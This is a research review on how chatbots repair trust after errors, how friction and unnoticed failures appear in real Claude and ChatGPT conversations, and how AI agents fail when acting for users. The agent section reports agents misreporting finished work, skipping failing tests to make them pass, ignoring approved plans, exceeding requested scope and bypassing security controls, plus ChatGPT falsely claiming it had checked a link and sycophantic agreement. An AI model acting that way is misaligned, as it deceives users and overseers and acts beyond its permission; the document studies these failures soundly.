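Researchers who study trust repair have tested which apologies, explanations and corrections people prefer and which best protect trust. They have less often tested whether people make better decisions afterwards.

### Three ways of saying sorry

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology from language-model chatbots. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one also gave the cause of the error, and the empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm the error might do.

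The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking because it had ignored a time zone. In another, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the third, the chatbot hallucinated a reference to a journal article on mindfulness.

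Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correct answer. They judged every pair of apologies for every error, nine pairs in all. The researchers ranked the apologies with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each option from people's choices:

chance of choosing A over B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If one apology were twice as strong as another, participants would choose it two times out of three. Participants also commented on each error in their own words, and the researchers sorted the comments into categories.

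| Error | Preferred apology | Called the error minor | Expressed distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote | 18% | 9% |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, with no significant difference between the other two | 40% | 15% |
| Invented reference | No significant preference | No figure given | 18% |

The 15% is less certain than the other figures because it appears in the paper's text but the matching table entry is blank. The comments may also understate distrust, since participants could distrust the chatbot without saying so. Participants were divided on the biased advice, and 19% called it a major error. In separate ratings, they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after either of the other errors.

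About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they liked having an explanation. But after the biased advice, the explanation was that the training data contained stereotypes, and some people took this as an excuse. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

These results show which apology wording people like when the chatbot also fixes the problem, but not whether any of the apologies restored trust, because every apology came with a successful correction and no participant saw a correction without an apology. Real users often get an apology and another wrong answer, which may be one reason insults were more common after apologies in the 2023 chat logs.

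In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. They trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and early admissions tended to work better. Admitting a mistake can also help with the task, since a builder who learns that an instruction was wrong can go back and move the brick.

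Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies: Beyond bullshit* that chatbots cannot really apologise, because they echo what humans say and lack the moral agency that would make an apology matter. In practice, a person's serious apology gives some reason to expect better behaviour, since it includes a commitment to try not to repeat the offence. A chatbot can produce the same words with no change in how it will answer the next question.

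An explanation can at least help the user know what to expect. The chatbot that invented the reference said that it answered from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification". A reader who took this seriously would check the next reference too. The explanation would then have been useful because it made the reader more cautious, but it would count as a failure if success were measured by restored trust.

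### Correcting itself or leaving it to others

A chatbot that corrects itself before anyone complains shows the user that it can find a mistake, which an apology alone does not. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who makes the correction. They recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed.

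After more small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry and a third from a web page. Participants rated their belief in the claim before and after the correction, and Drew's trustworthiness and expertise at the end, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The main comparisons cover 102 people.

| Who made the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
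|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The fall in belief did not differ significantly between the groups, but Drew's ratings were significantly higher when Drew made the correction. A likely reason is that evidence about spinach can change someone's mind whoever presents it, but a correction from Dr. Kerry also shows that Drew was wrong and gives no sign that Drew would have noticed.

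Participants' comments support this explanation. Those who saw Drew correct itself often called it honest or treated the error as a good-faith mistake. In the other groups, some people judged Drew's earlier friendliness more harshly. One thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

Sen and Lee found that Drew's credibility was higher after self-correction than after correction by someone else. They conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They measured credibility only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether it returned to its earlier level. In the comments, one person said they had lost no trust, but for some others trust did not fully return. The study also had no group that heard the false claim without a correction. Such a group might have rated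 Drew highest, because its members would have had no reason for doubt.

Some of the renewed trust was also mistaken. One participant said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had shown no ability to find mistakes. For an ordinary chatbot, self-correction is good evidence of reliability only if it regularly catches real errors and leaves correct answers alone. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which self-correction improved people's opinion of a voice assistant after a mistake but could harm it when there was nothing to correct.

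Drew's small talk may also have played a part. Among people who saw Drew correct itself, those who had shared more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. If small talk does make users more willing to accept a chatbot's corrections, it might also make them more willing to accept its false claims.

### A friend and a servant lose money

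People had nothing at stake when they rated Drew. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026) also measured behaviour, by having 132 students in Shanghai play an investment game. In each of seven rounds, a student received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A research assistant in a nearby room secretly played Tobi from a script.

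For about half of the students, Tobi acted as an equal and called them "friend". For the others, it called itself their servant and addressed them as "Master". The researchers fixed the results so that both versions lost money in rounds four and six. In each round, students chose their investment before they saw the result and rated their trust afterwards, so the first loss could affect trust ratings from round four but investment only from round five. The table gives averages for all students.

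| Round | Result | Coins invested | Trust after the result, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain | 70.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Gain | 75.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | Gain | No figure given | 8.2 |
| 4 | Loss | 76.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | Gain | 71.0 | 7.3 |
| 6 | Loss | 73.9 | 5.5 |
| 7 | Gain | 79.3 | 7.1 |

Trust fell sharply after each loss, but investment changed much less. After the first loss, students still invested 71 coins. After the second, trust was at its lowest, yet they invested more in the final round than in any earlier one. The researchers suggest students invested so much because it was their last chance.

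Students with the friendly Tobi invested more at first than those with the servant Tobi, averaging 76.0 coins against 65.7 in round one and 82.4 against 69.2 in round two. From round three onwards, the difference was no longer significant. After the first loss, trust ratings fell significantly less for the friend (1.53 points) than for the servant (2.58 points). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their investment fell, or in how much their investment and trust recovered in the following round. Overall trust at the end was also about the same.

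In Mou and colleagues' tests, Tobi's friendly manner reduced the immediate fall in how much students said they trusted it, but had no detectable effect on how far they kept following its advice. These results support only part of the researchers' conclusion that friendship with a chatbot limited the damage to trust and helped it recover. The researchers cite relatively stable investment as evidence for that conclusion.

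The investments are also an imperfect measure of trust. The top five players had a chance to become paid campus ambassadors for the fictional art company, so a large bet could make sense even for a player who doubted the advice. A loss on the art market is less clearly the chatbot's fault than a false statement about spinach.

In round two, before anything had gone wrong, a friendly manner led students to invest about 13 more coins, although the advice was no better. With a typical gain of 30%, they earned about four coins more than the others, but they would have lost about four coins more if the round had ended in a 30% loss.

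### When restoring trust helps and when it harms

After a chatbot makes an error, a short message can raise trust without any change in accuracy. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) showed this with 300 people. Participants judged a simulated AI's attempts to identify either animals or shapes, some of them familiar and some not. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

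Before the last set, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, said its model had been updated or sent no message, depending on the group. The update was fictional, and the AI was equally accurate in every group. Yet people told about the update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than people who got no message. They also trusted it more than participants had at the start, when it was just as accurate. An apology led to more trust than a denial, but the researchers report no significant advantage for an apology over no message.

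In this experiment, the AI did improve after the message, so people were right to trust it more than they had when it was performing badly. If its accuracy had stayed at 20%, the same message would have encouraged them to accept mostly wrong answers.

A simple calculation shows when extra reliance pays. Suppose a user follows the chatbot on some questions and answers the rest alone, and is no better at resisting its wrong answers than its right ones. If a repair message makes the user follow the chatbot more often, then:

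change in user's accuracy = increase in reliance × (chatbot's accuracy − user's own accuracy)

The same apology can raise or lower a user's accuracy, depending on how often the chatbot is right, even if the user feels the same about the apology in both cases. For example, a user who is right 60% of the time alone might follow the chatbot on 50% of questions before an apology and 80% after it. The user's accuracy would then rise from 75% to 84% if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but fall from 50% to 44% if the chatbot is right only 40% of the time.

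In their experiment on checking answers, Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was right, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct final answer. When the chatbot was wrong, the same increase was associated with only about 0.7 times the odds. Across all the questions, these associations cancelled out, and trust had no significant link with accuracy. The results are correlational and the experiment did not test trust repair, but they are what one would expect if trust makes people follow good and bad advice alike.

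Users might correct the problem themselves if they could tell which kind of chatbot they had. Pareek and colleagues found some sign of this. People were more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar animal when it had just identified a familiar one correctly. That is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both, but a chatbot can be excellent at grammar and poor at tax law. Jones and colleagues found that people who never see the right answers have even less evidence to judge by. A persuasive apology would remove one of their few reasons for caution.

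### The case for repair

Leaving trust damaged has drawbacks too. The experiments on algorithm aversion showed that people who have seen a good adviser make mistakes may turn to a less accurate one. Likewise, a customer may give up on a good chatbot after it misunderstands one question, and a timely correction could prevent that.

The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these fully repaired trust. The researchers warned that people could miss out on a robot's benefits if they never give it the chance to learn from its mistakes. However, this argument assumes that the robot does learn, and people are right to stop trusting one that keeps making the same mistake.

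Some users return to an assistant after an error without any apology. Baughan and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their voice assistants and collected 199 examples of failures. After a failure, people often stopped using the assistant for that task briefly, then resumed. They often rebuilt their trust with simple requests, such as playing music. This takes longer than reading an apology, but it gives the user real evidence of what the assistant can do, at little risk. That evidence only covers easy tasks, though, and an assistant that finds the right song may still send a message to the wrong person.

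Apologies also seem to become less effective as failures accumulate. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research on robots that found this pattern for apologies, explanations and promises, and found that a broken promise damaged trust more than simpler kinds of repair. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology after a failure restored people's opinion of a robot's communication well but their opinion of its competence only partly. The researchers suggest that after repeated errors a robot should switch to checking its work, asking a person to confirm its next step or handing the task to a safer fallback. Unlike another apology, these measures could prevent the next error.

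Trying to win back trust is therefore most justified when the chatbot is more accurate than the user's alternative and the error was unusual. A company can estimate both from its own records, but a customer who has just received one wrong answer usually can't, so the company has reason to fix the fault before it works on the wording of the apology.

### Evidence of better outcomes

Some research on repair doesn't involve users. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for recovering from errors in a suitable tone, and AI judges scored the results. The average score rose from 48.9% to 76.7%. But the researchers triggered each recovery by writing "I don't think that is right", whether or not the first answer contained a mistake, so a chatbot could score well by gracefully abandoning a correct answer.

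An experiment that varied both the chatbot's message after an error and its later accuracy would give better evidence. For example, people could fill in expense claims with a chatbot's help, earn money for each correct claim and switch to a written guide whenever they liked. After an early mistake, the chatbot would say nothing about it, apologise, or correct itself and name the rule it had misapplied. After that, it would be right 90% of the time for half the participants and 40% of the time for the rest.

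The main result would be the number of correct claims, including those from people who switched to the guide. Leaving them out would hide the harm done by driving users away. The researchers should also count how often people accepted right and wrong answers. A message that raised both equally would only have made the chatbot more persuasive. A useful repair would help people keep using the accurate chatbot without making them accept more wrong answers from either chatbot. Participants would need to return a week later, because a single session can't show whether someone has given up on a chatbot for good.

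A company could run a similar test with real customers by randomly varying how its chatbot responds to a reported error, then comparing satisfaction scores with how many refunds arrived and how many customers had to ask again. The message with the highest satisfaction score might not be the one that leads to the best outcomes. For example, "Please check the date on your receipt before you rely on this" may satisfy customers less than a warm apology but could prevent more rejected claims.

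## Friction and unnoticed failure in real conversations

Trust repair begins only after the user or the chatbot notices an error. Experiments are a poor guide to how often that happens in everyday use, because researchers choose the tasks and plant the errors. Two research groups have studied real conversations instead. One measured friction in recent conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and the other searched older ChatGPT conversations for failures that users never mentioned.

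*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations that free and paying users had on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample left out Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, so the results may not apply to people who delegate whole jobs to an agent.

### How a model labelled conversations that nobody read

The researchers, from Stanford University, wrote questions, and an Anthropic tool called Clio had a language model answer them for every conversation. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. The first question about friction was whether a conversation contained any "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". The instructions gave wrong outputs, misunderstandings, unmet expectations and failed attempts as examples. If the answer was yes, the model described the problem, its source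 and what the user did about it.

The model also classified friction as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or a better result; unproductive if it caused confusion, delay or a lack of progress; and mixed if it did both. The tool then sorted the answers into categories. The researchers received only descriptions of these categories, their sizes and figures on how they overlapped.

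This method protects users' privacy but makes mislabelled conversations hard to find. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At first, the model's labels matched the researchers' in 56% of cases. The researchers then reworded the questions until every label matched, which is weak evidence of accuracy because they had fitted the wording to those same ten conversations. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions its outside researchers had tested on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude conversations.

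Anthropic supplied the data for this study of its own product, ran the tool and made the model that did the labelling. Its contract with the researchers let it review the results for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude, but the researchers were free to publish findings the company disliked. Anthropic altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories and told the researchers which ones and why. It has published the totals, so others can check the calculations but not the labels.

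### Where friction started

The model detected friction in 49.7% of conversations. Even a single message to clear up a misunderstanding counts as friction, so these conversations didn't necessarily fail. The table shows where the friction started.

| Source | Share of conversations with friction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | Requests that left out necessary details (18.8%) |
| The chatbot | 38.6% | Limits on what it could do (28.5%), hallucination (8.3%) |
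| Both | 42.0% | Unclear requests that the chatbot then misinterpreted |

Hallucination caused the friction in 8.3% of the conversations that had any, or about 4% of the whole sample. The real rate of false statements may be higher, because a model given only the conversation can miss a false statement for the same reason the user did.

Friction seldom led to rudeness. The model rated users as rude in 0.9% of all conversations and as blunt (giving short commands without polite phrasing) in 81.5%. Even if every rude user had run into friction, more than 98% of the conversations with friction would have had no rudeness. This agrees with the low rates of hostility in the 2023 chat logs, though a user can be frustrated without showing it. Anthropic also describes early results from a University of Oxford group that used similar data to study how people feel during conversations. People tended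 to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed with them and to seem satisfied where it simply helped.

### A wrong guess and the work built on it

In the largest group of cases, the user and the chatbot both contributed to the problem. Shao and colleagues give an example from WildChat in which a user asked ChatGPT for a funny YouTube script where "the NK" answers the web's most asked questions. ChatGPT assumed that "NK" meant North Korea and, without asking, wrote a full script with seven questions and jokes about Kim Jong-un, ninjas and slow internet.

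The user replied, "NK as in Night King", a villain from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The jokes about North Korea were useless, so the chatbot wrote a new script. The researchers class this as productive friction because the correction led to what the user wanted. The error was also easy to catch because the first line of the original script mentioned North Korea.

The same sequence can do more harm when the guess is harder to see. Suppose a manager asks for a budget based on last year's spending. The chatbot uses the calendar year, but the company's financial year ends in June. It adds up the wrong months, draws a chart from the totals and writes a summary for the board. The arithmetic is correct and the totals, chart and summary agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the manager spots it at the end, all three need redoing; otherwise, the board gets the wrong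 budget. The chatbot could have avoided this by asking which year the manager meant.

### What users did next

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users took active steps to deal with it. About half of the users who met friction (49.7%, coincidentally also the overall friction rate) made a direct repair, such as correcting the chatbot or pasting in a missing document. Another 22.3% repeated or reworded their request. Users who pressured Claude to drop a refusal also counted as active, so active responses weren't always constructive. Passive responses included changing the subject, or telling the chatbot that its answer was bad without saying why.

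Some responses were followed by progress more often than others. The table lists three specific responses and two broader groups.

| What the user did | Share that ended productively |
|---|---|
| Challenged the chatbot's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example by asking a clarifying question (whole group) | 67.1% |
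| Made a direct repair (whole group) | 61.8% |

Rewording a request was less productive than challenging or correcting the chatbot. It ended unproductively in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user was rewording a request after an image was removed. One likely reason is that a challenge or correction gives the chatbot new information. A user who asks for the same loan calculation in different words, for example, hasn't pointed out that the first answer ignored the monthly fee.

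These figures don't show that users would do better by challenging the chatbot's reasoning instead of rewording their requests. People who can find a flaw in its reasoning probably know more about the subject, and their problems may be easier to fix. When the chatbot needs an image that is no longer there, challenging its reasoning would hardly work better than rewording the request. To measure the effect of how users react, researchers would have to give people the same chatbot error and randomly assign their reactions.

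A conversation can also end productively without reaching a correct answer. In another WildChat example, a user asked which synthesiser Roy Ayers had used on "Everybody Loves the Sunshine". The chatbot suggested an ARP Odyssey. The user thought it sounded more like a Minimoog, and the chatbot conceded that it could have been either. Shao and colleagues call this exchange unproductive because the chatbot gave way without evidence. If the chatbot had agreed more firmly, a model labelling the conversation might have counted the exchange as a successful correction, even if the user was wrong.

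Chatbots sometimes fail to fix an error even when the user complains repeatedly. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examines WildChat conversations in which users confronted ChatGPT about its errors. One user asked for a link to the support page for an Acer laptop, correctly objected each time the link was wrong, and still had to find the page alone. When the user made the complaint quoted in the thesis's title, ChatGPT apologized again and said the link might have changed "since I last checked", though Erdal points out that it had never checked the link.

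The counts also miss people who gave up on a conversation and started a new one, because Shao and colleagues could not link separate conversations by the same person. Only 0.8% of users who met friction restarted within the same conversation.

### What changed with the stakes

Shao and colleagues also had the model sort tasks into four tiers by how hard a mistake would be to undo, how many people outside the conversation would see it and how much damage it could do. The table shows an example of each tier from the model's instructions. The last column gives the share of conversations in which users mainly *adapted* the output, meaning they reworked it substantially to suit their needs.

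| Tier | Example | Share of classified tasks | Users mainly adapted the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | An update to internal documentation | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 52% |

The top two tiers make up 56% of the classified tasks, or about 37% of all conversations, because 34% of conversations had no task to classify. The consequential tier includes some fairly ordinary work, such as the client email, but about 8% of all conversations involved a high-stakes task. In the preliminary study for the second Boost Bank experiment, people said they were less willing to use a chatbot for riskier requests. The Claude data don't contradict this, because they don't include the serious tasks that people chose to handle without a chatbot.

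Legal and financial guidance had the highest average tier, and 24% of its tasks were high-stakes. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked below software development and creative writing, perhaps partly because the tiers give weight to how many other people a mistake affects. A wrong answer about whether to stop taking a medicine mainly affects the person asking, but it could do far more harm than a badly worded client email.

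People put more effort into conversations about serious tasks. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and requests were about 20% more specific on the researchers' scale. The share of users who mainly accepted the output unchanged was also lower, at 13% compared with 21%. However, some of the extra turns may reflect harder tasks or more friction rather than greater care. People may also edit the output after they leave the chat, so unedited use is probably less common than these figures suggest.

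In the top tier, the share of users who mainly adapted the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations or more detail rose from 11% to 21%. Critiquing was most common for operational tasks, at 18%, and also declined in the top tier. Shao and colleagues describe this in their results as people scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusions they warn that human oversight may weaken where it matters most.

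The data fit both readings. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be looking for mistakes, or may have accepted the contract and want to know what it says. It would help to know whether the user then changed the clause, showed it to a lawyer or signed the contract, but these steps usually happen outside the chat.

### Failures that users did not mention

Friction usually leaves some trace in a conversation, but a wrong answer that the user accepts may not. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without their names. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

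A failure was *visible* if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, repeating the request or expressing frustration. It was *invisible* if the user gave no sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof's model detected failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the failures were all invisible, in 12% they were all visible, and the other 9% were *mixed*, with failures of both kinds. A company that looked only for such reactions would therefore miss most of the conversations that went wrong.

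The researchers sorted the invisible failures, including those in mixed conversations, into eight types. A conversation could belong to more than one.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops replying, without complaint, while the request is still unresolved |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
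| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | The user or chatbot fixes part of the problem but not all of it |
| Mystery failure | The user does not get what they wanted, and no other type explains why |

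The walkaway was the most common type, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Each of these three occurred in more conversations than all the visible failures combined. The mystery failure occurred in only ten conversations. The North Korea script would have been a silent mismatch if the user had read it and left without comment.

The 79% partly reflects how people used WildChat. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among failures in longer conversations, the invisible share was still 50%, but that figure excludes people who asked one question and left, some of whom may have noticed the error.

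Walkaways are especially hard to interpret. A person who stops after getting a recipe may have gone to cook it, even if the recipe left out the oven temperature. When the labelling models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 91% with the method the researchers chose, in which each model saw only a short report of signals such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error".

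The researchers chose this method because it produced the most agreement across the whole task. But both models worked from the same report, which makes agreement more likely even if the report is wrong. Potts and Sudhof argue that the newer models were capable enough to recognise older models' mistakes. This is plausible for an obvious factual error but less so for a user's unstated goal, which any reader would have to guess from a single message.

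The researchers tested whether better models solve the problem by having four later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, although Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The finding about invisibility is much weaker, because no user could reply to the new answers.

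The test also covered two signals related to wrong guesses: answering without first clarifying the request, and making unstated assumptions. The first appeared for 39.5% of the original replies and 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the second for 15.8% and 10.0%. The lower rates are encouraging, but the labelling models agreed on either signal only slightly more than chance would predict, so the exact rates are unreliable.

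### Skilled users meet more failures

If the invisible share depends on users noticing and objecting, it should be lower for skilled chatbot users. Potts and Sudhof tested this in *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), using WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, with 20,969 in the main analysis. A model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, from minimal to high. Refining the output over several turns counted as skilled behaviour, and accepting it passively counted as unskilled.

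| Measure | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Share that were mixed | 2% | 19% |

Skilled users encountered more failures, probably in part because they attempted harder tasks. They also objected much more often, and their conversations more often partially recovered. After the researchers adjusted for task complexity, conversation length and the number of skilled behaviours, greater skill was associated with fewer failures and with a larger share of failures being visible.

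Skilled users still missed some failures, however. Mixed conversations also contain something the user missed, as when someone catches three bugs in a program but not the fourth. Adding these to the invisible ones and multiplying by the overall failure rate gives the share of conversations with at least one unnoticed failure, which is about 26% for the most skilled users and 21% for the least skilled. Skilled users had unnoticed failures about as often as everyone else, or slightly more often, but their tasks were about twice as complex by the researchers' scale.

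Skill and visible failure are also linked partly because of how they were defined. The model rated skill from behaviour in the conversation, including whether the user questioned and refined the answers. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it. A person who corrects the chatbot therefore tends to score higher on both. Each rating also covers only one conversation, so an expert who types a quick request and leaves can look like a beginner.

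Potts and Sudhof conclude that companies should encourage users to engage with the output instead of removing all friction, even if users are less satisfied at the time. The correlations make this worth testing but can't show that it would work. A company could ask half of its users to name one thing they would change before accepting a draft, then have experts compare the final drafts from both groups. Beginners might find real problems, or they might change sentences that were fine.

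### What a complaint can and cannot do

When users object to a chatbot's error, it can be corrected, but an error they don't mention remains. A company that counts every objection against its chatbot may therefore reward the wrong design. If it makes the chatbot sound more certain, complaints may fall either because the answers are better or because users have stopped questioning them.

Friction is useful when it reveals something that one side didn't know, such as what "NK" stands for, but it isn't good in itself. The user looking for an Acer link would have been better off getting the right page the first time, and no one benefits from an unclear menu or a chatbot that asks five questions before converting a file. A chatbot can often get missing information with less friction by asking before it starts, or by stating its assumption in the first line so the user can correct it.

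People object more reliably when they can find out that the answer is wrong. In the ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code, and an error message is the kind of ground-truth feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed before they learned to discount a bad adviser. Programmers also tend to know their subject, so feedback may not be the whole explanation. Some users in Erdal's examples tested the chatbot with a question they could already answer. This can expose a bad chatbot, but a correct reply about a familiar topic doesn't guarantee one about an unfamiliar topic.

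A company can learn more by checking conversations in which nobody complained. Suppose its chatbot handles 10,000 refund requests a month and 120 customers report an error. Staff compare a random 500 of the other 9,880 conversations with the payment records and find 25 wrong answers. The company can then expect about 494 unreported errors, roughly four times the number reported. After a redesign, complaints might fall to 60. If the next check finds 30 wrong answers in 500, unreported errors have risen to about 596, and total errors have increased even though complaints have halved.

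## Agents that act for the user: failures that are costly and hard to notice

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by opening files, running commands and sending messages. When an agent acts for a user, the user no longer gets to read the output before deciding whether to act on it. A customer who gets the wrong refund deadline from a chatbot can still check the date before sending the claim, but if an agent sends the claim, the mistake has already happened by the time the customer reads about it. The user also cannot undo some of the agent's actions, such as sending an email.

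Users also leave most of the method to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user's message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a folder may learn only afterwards that it deleted old drafts.

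### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied delegation failures, their term for cases in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They read a sample of posts and listed the failures they found, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed. The final list has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. It leaves out cases where the agent could not solve a problem, because the researchers wanted to study how agents behave with the authority they have.

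A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example from a user's post |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan, and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent said it had updated 15 files, but had not updated one of them |
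| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, and the agent began rewriting the document |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent revealed the names and booking times of real customers |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Told to make failing software tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

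The most common single failure was an agent that kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share of termination and resource failures grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users then gave them larger tasks, which leave more room for waste. But these are shares of complaints, so one group's share can grow simply because another's shrinks.

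None of these figures measures how often agents fail. People tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and they cannot report a failure they never noticed. In a test sample, the labelling model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. It probably missed a larger share in the full collection, because most posts in the test sample were ones it had already flagged.

The researchers surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether anything similar had happened to them. The most widely experienced failures were agreeing with the user against the evidence (15 of 17 people), excessive flattery or apology (13 of 16) and unjustified confidence (13 of 17). These three made up only 6.3% of the failures on Reddit. Across all 23 kinds, the number of reports on Reddit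 was almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced the failure (a rank correlation of 0.03).

Asking people to recall failures worked no better. Participants were asked at the start to describe a failure of their own, and none mentioned flattery or apology. People may put up with a flattering agent for months without thinking of the flattery as a failure. The survey is also limited because only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, and a failure that happened once counted the same as one that happens every day.

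### Serious failures that people expect to miss

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and claiming to have done something the agent had not done. Asking too many questions is easy to notice but does little damage.

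These ratings are opinions about scenarios of roughly 150 words, so they do not measure how often people overlook real failures. Raters may also have judged some failures more serious because they were hidden. Even so, complaints about agents, like complaints about chatbots, may leave out the failures that matter most.

People were significantly less willing to delegate again after an agent had bypassed a security control than after other kinds of failure. Their willingness averaged 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had experienced a failure themselves were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who had only imagined one, and they rated the failure 0.60 points less serious.

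Some people probably get used to failures and stop worrying, but this survey doesn't show that people generally do, because all its participants were still using agents, nearly all of them often. Someone who gave up after losing a month's work would not have taken part. The failures that participants had noticed were also probably the less harmful ones.

A failure could also cause a lot of extra work and still be rated as not very serious. One participant found that an agent had changed far more code than requested, so they threw all the changes away and made the small correction by hand. This participant called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

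### Regretting a task that went well

A user can also be unhappy with an agent that has done the job. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term *delegation regret* for regret that an agent acted without the user's approval, even if the result was good. They had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

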